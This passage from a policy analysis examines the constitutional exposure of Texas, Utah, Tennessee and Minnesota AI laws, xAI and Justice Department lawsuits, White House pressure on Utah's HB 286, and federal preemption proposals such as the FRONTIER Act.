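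Utah's main disclosure rule fits this test well because it requires only a short factual statement that the customer is talking to AI. xAI has failed to block a more demanding disclosure law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge found that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A win there would not necessarily help a company in Utah, because it could not claim that saying "this is an AI" reveals a trade secret.

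Utah's separate law on mental-health chatbots is a little more open to challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing. An advertiser might compare that law to Utah's ban on targeting ads based on users' messages. But the Court suggested that a broader privacy law with narrow exceptions would be easier to defend, and Utah's law also generally restricts selling or sharing the data.

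In Texas, the sexual deepfake ban is narrow enough to survive most challenges, because it has a sole-intent requirement and the state's underlying deepfake crime depends on the depicted person's lack of consent. The ban on sexual text chats in which an AI poses as a child is harder to defend. The Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that the government cannot ban sexual material that is not obscene and involved no real child merely because it appears to show minors. A written conversation with a fictional character may fall under that rule. Texas could answer that such systems endanger children, or ask judges to read the ban as covering only obscene chats.

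TRAIGA also bans systems intentionally aimed at encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state can punish people for advocating crime only when they intend to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The Texas ban does not require imminence, so it might cover a chatbot designed to encourage sit-ins. The state would have a much easier case against a chatbot designed to encourage suicide. It is also unclear how far the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat chatbot output as speech.

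These bans are difficult to challenge in advance because a company must usually show that it plans to do something the law arguably prohibits, and few would tell a judge that they intend to build a chatbot that encourages suicide. A company could more easily challenge a particular investigation. In 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order blocking Attorney General Ken Paxton's demand for records from the advocacy group Media Matters, which had accused Paxton of retaliating against its reporting. A court could block a similar use of TRAIGA's investigative powers for the same reason without threatening the rest of the act.

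The ELVIS Act restricts much more speech that people want to produce. The Supreme Court has allowed states to protect performers since *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), in which a television station broadcast a human cannonball's entire act. But Tennessee's act now reaches well beyond advertising, to songs, jokes and political videos. Its exceptions follow the First Amendment, so a judge can excuse any protected use, which makes the whole act hard to strike down.

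The tool clause is also vulnerable because liability depends on the tool's "primary purpose or function", not on what its maker knew. A developer could argue that this punishes it for its customers' choices and discourages it from offering a tool with lawful uses. It could also argue that the phrase is too vague to follow, as xAI said of several terms in Colorado's act. Tennessee would reply that the clause targets only tools made mainly for unauthorized copying. That reply would work better against a celebrity-clone site than against a general voice-cloning service.

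### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

A lawsuit in Minnesota may show how much a state must prove about what an AI toolmaker knew or intended. In May 2026, Minnesota banned companies from letting users make realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, whether or not they knew about or intended the image. xAI, whose Grok chatbot can edit photos, sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect. It argued that the law has no exceptions for consent, art or parody, and would punish the company for letting users "nudify" themselves.

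On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it comment on a case without joining it. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reports that the department contrasted the ban with federal laws that require knowledge, apply to adults only when they have not consented, and exempt matters of public concern. As an example, the department cited an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota's definition of an intimate part might cover.

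Minnesota replied that the ban has many valid uses and that xAI had not shown that the invalid ones outweighed them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) also argued that any free speech interest belonged to Grok's users and that xAI could adjust its tool at little cost.

On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the public interest strongly favored the state. He did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026), so the ruling is not a precedent for the constitutionality of such bans.

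xAI appealed, and on October 2 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) carried the news). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider an appellant's chances before granting such a request, so this is a mildly bad sign for Minnesota. But without reasons, nobody can tell which of xAI's arguments the judges found persuasive.

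In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) wrote in November that the Eighth Circuit appeal over Minnesota's deepfake ban may settle what state of mind AI companies must have before a state can hold them liable. If the court requires knowledge or intent, the Texas deepfake ban would easily meet that standard, but developers would gain a good argument against Tennessee's tool clause. If the court upholds Minnesota's ban, the Texas and Tennessee laws would both look safer because they are narrower. The decision would not bind courts in Texas, Utah or Tennessee, which are in three other circuits, but judges there would probably consider it.

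### Equal protection and the Colorado case

The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause restricts laws that treat people differently based on race, sex or certain other characteristics. Courts apply the strictest test to racial classifications, and a state also needs a strong justification for treating men and women differently.

xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, claiming violations of the First Amendment, the dormant Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department joined on April 24 with a complaint about equal protection alone. It had two objections:

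- By making companies responsible for unintentional gaps between groups, the act would push them to adjust their models by race or sex. In hiring, where one applicant's gain is another's loss, the department said this would amount to discrimination.
- The act exempted AI systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which the department said authorized discrimination without sufficient justification.

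The Justice Department may have chosen equal protection partly for a practical reason: the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets it join a private equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important to the public. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) observed in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the complaint did not discuss the act's effects on other states, even though the December order had suggested interstate commerce as a ground. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction.

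The court never had to decide whether the department's theory was correct, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the act on May 14. The new law relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The department got much of what it wanted, but it is hard to say how much the federal lawsuit contributed, since Polis and the state's attorney general had both had doubts about the original act.

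The theory would be close to useless against Texas because TRAIGA bans only intentional discrimination and has no exemption for diversity programs. An employer who secretly tuned a hiring tool to favor women could violate the law. The Utah and Tennessee laws do not regulate discrimination.

### Which provisions look most exposed

The table ranks the main provisions by how likely a well-prepared challenger is to win at least in part. The ratings are judgments based on existing cases and do not reflect who is likely to sue.

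| Statute | Provision | Strongest ground | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | Liability for makers of cloning tools | First Amendment | Moderate; higher for tools with many lawful uses |
| TRAIGA | Sexual text chats in which an AI poses as a child | First Amendment | Moderate |
| ELVIS Act | Publishing an unauthorized imitation | First Amendment; Section 230 for websites | Moderate for particular uses, low for the whole rule |
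| TRAIGA | Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | First Amendment | Low to moderate |
| Utah's mental-health chatbot law | Limits on using messages for advertising | First Amendment | Low to moderate |
| TRAIGA | Child sexual abuse images and sexual deepfakes | First Amendment | Low |
| Utah AI Policy Act | Disclosure of AI | First Amendment | Low |
| TRAIGA | Intentional discrimination | Equal protection | Very low |

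### Why the first targets were elsewhere

Early predictions of which states would be sued first, like the suggestions for the Commerce list, focused on Democratic-led states. Manatt named Colorado and California, and Bullock also considered New York a likely target. Some reports added Texas and Utah, most likely because they were among the few states with general AI statutes. The early predictions did not include Minnesota because it had not yet passed its ban.

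Colorado and Minnesota are the only states whose AI laws the department is known to have opposed in court, and both have Democratic governors. Politics probably explains part of this, but the legal arguments against these two states' laws are also stronger than those against Texas's. Colorado's original act covered unintentional discrimination and Minnesota's ban applies regardless of intent, while nearly all of Texas's prohibitions require intent.

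Tennessee is the best test of whether the department is sparing an ally, because the tool clause in its ELVIS Act shares some of the features that the department criticized in Minnesota's law. But the ELVIS Act applies only where authorization is lacking and makes exceptions for parody and news, so a federal lawyer could distinguish the two laws without mentioning party.

Even if the federal government did not challenge Tennessee's laws, private companies still could. xAI itself started both the Colorado and Minnesota cases. An AI company sued by a singer under the ELVIS Act could also raise the First Amendment, copyright law or Section 230 in its defense.

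## How the White House and Republican legislators fought over new laws

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The House had already passed a version of the bill that would have blocked such laws for ten years. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, led the effort to remove the moratorium.

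At a Senate hearing that May on digital copies of real people, Blackburn cited her state's ELVIS Act and argued that Congress should not suspend state protections before it had passed federal ones. In late June she accepted a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the Senate's version. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But the exemption would not have covered laws that placed an undue or disproportionate burden on AI systems, and a company that was sued over a voice-cloning tool could have argued that the ELVIS Act did so. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day after accepting it.

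Opposition to preemption was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed, but he continued to support the idea behind it. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Representative Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, writes that the White House next tried to put the moratorium into a defense bill. When that failed too, Trump signed the December order with Cruz standing beside him.

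### Utah's HB 286

The first Republican state to feel direct pressure after the order was Utah. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, which applied to large developers of the most advanced models. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), companies would have had to:

- review "catastrophic risks" and harms to children
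- post safety and child protection plans on their websites
- report safety incidents to Utah's AI policy office

The bill also protected employees who reported safety concerns and set civil penalties for companies that did not comply. Fiefia said the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had inspired the bill. Raine's family is suing OpenAI and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself.

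A committee of the Utah House backed the bill in late January 2026, but it stalled in early February. Around that time, White House officials began urging Fiefia to drop it. They spoke with him several times over about two weeks but offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, according to a source cited in Axios's *Scoop*. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. In the single sentence below the heading, the office stated that the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", without giving any legal grounds.

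Michael McKell, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, told reporters that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found those concerns hard to reconcile with the record of David Sacks, the White House adviser who led its AI policy. Sacks had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China, which Toscano considered a far greater security risk than Fiefia's bill.

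Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, answered the White House at a Politico event in Washington. He said regulation should be left to the states, and distinguished developing a model in competition with China from selling products to the public. "Once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state," he said, he would get involved, and he expected the Supreme Court to support him. Fiefia was more conciliatory and described the memo as the start of a partnership.

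By early March the bill was dead. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. But the bill had stalled before February 12, so the memo cannot fully explain its failure. The private conversations may have mattered more, and some legislators may have had their own doubts. Still, nobody has reported another obstacle that would explain why the bill stalled so suddenly after its committee vote.

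### What HB 286 showed about the child-safety exception

HB 286 tested how far the administration's promise to spare child safety laws extended. The exception formally covers only the White House's recommendation to Congress, but some commentators on the right had expected officials to leave child safety laws alone anyway. Fiefia's bill combined child protection plans with rules on catastrophic risk. If the White House had objected only to the rules on catastrophic risk, it could have asked Fiefia to remove them and keep the rest, but it instead called the bill unfixable.

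The White House does not appear to have opposed every child-safety law. Eight states under full Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Most of the new chatbot laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human, and address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The most likely explanation is that the White House tolerated rules on products used by children but would not let a state regulate the leading AI developers in the name of child safety. Cox's own distinction would not have protected all of HB 286, because much of the bill dealt with how companies develop models.

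### Republicans in other states

In the first week of March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned by the work of officials seeking to pressure lawmakers" in Utah and elsewhere. They said state AI laws were consistent with conservative principles and Trump's goals.

The same week, Florida's Senate passed an "AI Bill of Rights" that Governor Ron DeSantis supported. Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the state House, said he would not bring the bill up for a vote because he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. This defeat differed from Utah's because Perez openly agreed with the administration, so it is hard to tell whether any pressure was necessary.

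In Ohio, State Representative Thad Claggett was rewriting a bill to deny AI systems any form of legal personhood. Claggett had publicly defended state authority and signed the letter to Trump, but he told Axios that he would ask the White House for its views once the bill was ready. His plan suggests that the order could influence legislators without a lawsuit or a formal objection, even on a bill that would cost AI companies very little.

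Texas Republicans were divided. Cruz wanted Congress to override state laws, but Representative Chip Roy, one of the state's most conservative members of Congress, called preemption a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Governor Greg Abbott had signed TRAIGA but had also promised to protect the state's federal funding if Congress barred enforcement. The White House had no new Texas bill to fight because the legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years and next meets in January 2027. The state's main retreat had come in 2025, when Giovanni Capriglione rewrote TRAIGA.

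### The case for one national rule

An AI model is usually one product sold throughout the country. If states set different rules for how a company trains or tests it, the company must either build different versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere. If it follows the strictest rule, legislators in California or New York effectively decide what people in Texas can buy, and Texans cannot vote them out. OpenAI described an Illinois law on advanced models as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set the national standard. It meant this as praise and endorsed the law, but a supporter of preemption could make the same point as a complaint.

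Rules for the largest developers can also affect much smaller companies. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that represents start-ups, points out that many start-ups build their products on the leading models. A state law that delays a model or makes it more expensive affects these start-ups even when it exempts them. Start-ups that a state regulates directly have fewer lawyers than Google or OpenAI to keep track of the rules.

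The White House also argues that competition with China makes AI development a national matter. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House's legislative framework calls development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Federal officials have intelligence that a state legislature lacks, and can weigh a model's dangers against the risk of falling behind. Brennen notes that the administration restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds while opposing state laws on the same models.

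### The case for state laws

Opponents reply that the patchwork is much smaller than the administration suggests. The administration has cited about 1,200 AI-related bills in state legislatures, but most bills fail. By one count late in 2025, states had enacted only 136 of that year's 1,136 bills, and just 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026). On these figures, companies don't face a thousand sets of rules, but the complaint about large states remains, since a single California law can change how a company operates everywhere.

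On China, Trahan points out that California's law on advanced models has been in force since January 2026 and that many of the world's leading AI companies are still there. This is good evidence that companies can bear one fairly light transparency law, but weaker evidence of what would happen if dozens of states passed stricter and conflicting ones.

Republican legislators also have a simpler argument from federalism. States have long protected consumers and children, and they can respond to a new harm while Congress is still debating it. A bad state law does less damage than a bad federal one, and other states can learn from it. Roy's position shows that this argument appeals to conservatives who otherwise dislike regulation.

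The hardest objection for the White House to answer is that it tried to remove state rules before a federal rule existed to replace them. The argument for a single national standard does not support a moratorium without one. Such a moratorium would have given companies uniformity by leaving many harms unregulated except by general laws, such as those on fraud and product liability. The argument for preemption is much stronger when it comes with federal duties, and when it concerns training large models rather than selling chatbots to children.

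### Did the pressure reduce the number of state laws?

States enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, about 10 percent fewer than the 121 enacted by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, thinks federal pressure may have contributed to that second drop.

Legislative calendars explain part of the drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, so up to four of the ten missing states had no ordinary opportunity to legislate. Another ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session on July 1. Even if all ten passed one, the total would be 39, compared with 46 in all of 2025. Legislators in some states that passed laws in 2025 may also have seen less need for new ones, and an election year leaves less time for lawmaking.

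States under full Republican control were only slightly less likely to have passed an AI law than those under full Democratic control (61 percent against 69 percent), which suggests that the pressure did not work mainly through party loyalty. There is also no clear sign that the threat to broadband money deterred states, because the comparison depends on how California is counted. States without a new law had on average about $179 million more in BEAD funding than states with one. But if California, which was widely expected to legislate later in the year, is counted among the states with a new law, those states had about $94 million more on average. These averages also cover all BEAD money, whereas the order threatens only the part not needed for building networks.

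The pressure probably had more effect on what states passed. Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump’s push to stop patchwork* reaches the same conclusion. Legislators enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots and 28 on data centers, another topic on the order's list of exceptions. In the first half of the year, only Illinois's Democratic-controlled legislature passed a full safety law for advanced models. Connecticut, also run by Democrats, adopted only whistleblower protections. No Republican state did what HB 286 would have done.

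Even this pattern has other possible causes. Stories about teenagers harmed by chatbots would have drawn legislators to the subject without Trump's encouragement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the strictest state bills on advanced models had failed, while more modest ones, closer to what companies already did, became law. HB 286 is the best evidence that the White House stopped a law, but the totals do not show that this happened often.

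### What the proposals in Congress would override

The order cannot override state laws, so whether they stay in force depends largely on the wording Congress might adopt. Three proposals from 2026 would treat the Texas, Utah and Tennessee laws differently.

In its framework, published on March 20, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to stop states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and could decide how their own agencies use AI. TRAIGA would be most at risk because it bans developing, as well as deploying, AI systems for certain purposes. Utah's disclosure rule applies only to AI, so it might not count as a general law, but a company would struggle to argue that labeling a chat window is an undue burden. The ELVIS Act's ban on unauthorized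 imitations applies whether or not anyone used AI, but its clause on cloning tools would be more open to dispute.

In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In exchange, it would have turned the main duties in California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on advanced models into national requirements. The preemption would have expired after three years so that Congress would have to revisit the subject.

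The draft would have preserved state rules on the deployment, distribution, offering or use of AI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Utah's disclosure rule and the ELVIS Act would therefore have survived, since the ELVIS Act's clause on tools applies to people who distribute them or make them available. TRAIGA's bans on development would have been vulnerable, but Texas would have lost little in practice. It already cannot collect penalties over undeployed systems, and it could still have acted against companies that offered or used a banned system.

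A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock's organization, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for the most advanced models. But it opposed passing the draft as written and recommended narrower preemption with somewhat stronger federal powers.

The sponsors did narrow their proposal. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with Trahan and two more members from each party (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and reports of safety incidents (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Despite the word "new", the bill would also affect laws already in force, because it would stop states from enforcing such obligations. The sponsors'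 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

None of the three Republican-state laws imposes duties of this kind. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the Texas attorney general used TRAIGA to demand a developer's records about such a risk, the demand might conflict with section 9, but an ordinary investigation into discrimination or deepfakes would not. The bill also expressly preserves general laws, laws protecting minors and rules on a state's own use of AI.

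HB 286 would have fared worse, because Utah could not have required plans for catastrophic risk or reports of serious safety incidents, although it could probably have kept the child protection plans and the rules for whistleblowers. Yet the FRONTIER Act, proposed by a Republican congressman, would itself impose more requirements on the largest AI companies than HB 286, which the White House had called unfixable. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could help enforce these duties.

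The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of her updated version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The new version would give independent evaluators access inside the largest AI companies and let the government pause a model if its developer failed to control catastrophic risk. That month she also called for floor preemption, under which a federal rule displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force.

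| Proposal | TRAIGA | Utah AI Policy Act | ELVIS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | Bans on development at risk; limits on state agencies safe | Probably survives | Mostly survives; clause on tools uncertain |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Bans on development at risk for three years; the rest survives | Survives | Survives |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
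| Floor preemption | Survives unless Congress sets stricter rules on the same subjects | Same | Same |

Floor preemption would be the safest design for California, whose rules are comparatively strict, but it would offer less protection to states with light rules. For example, if Congress required every chatbot to identify itself from the start, most Utah businesses could no longer wait until someone asks, as state law allows. A floor limited to catastrophic risk would not affect the Texas, Utah or Tennessee laws.

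Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules and can veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could try to attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, as the White House did with its ban on state laws. But Trump will need Democratic votes for any preemption statute, and Democrats are unlikely to provide them without federal safety requirements.
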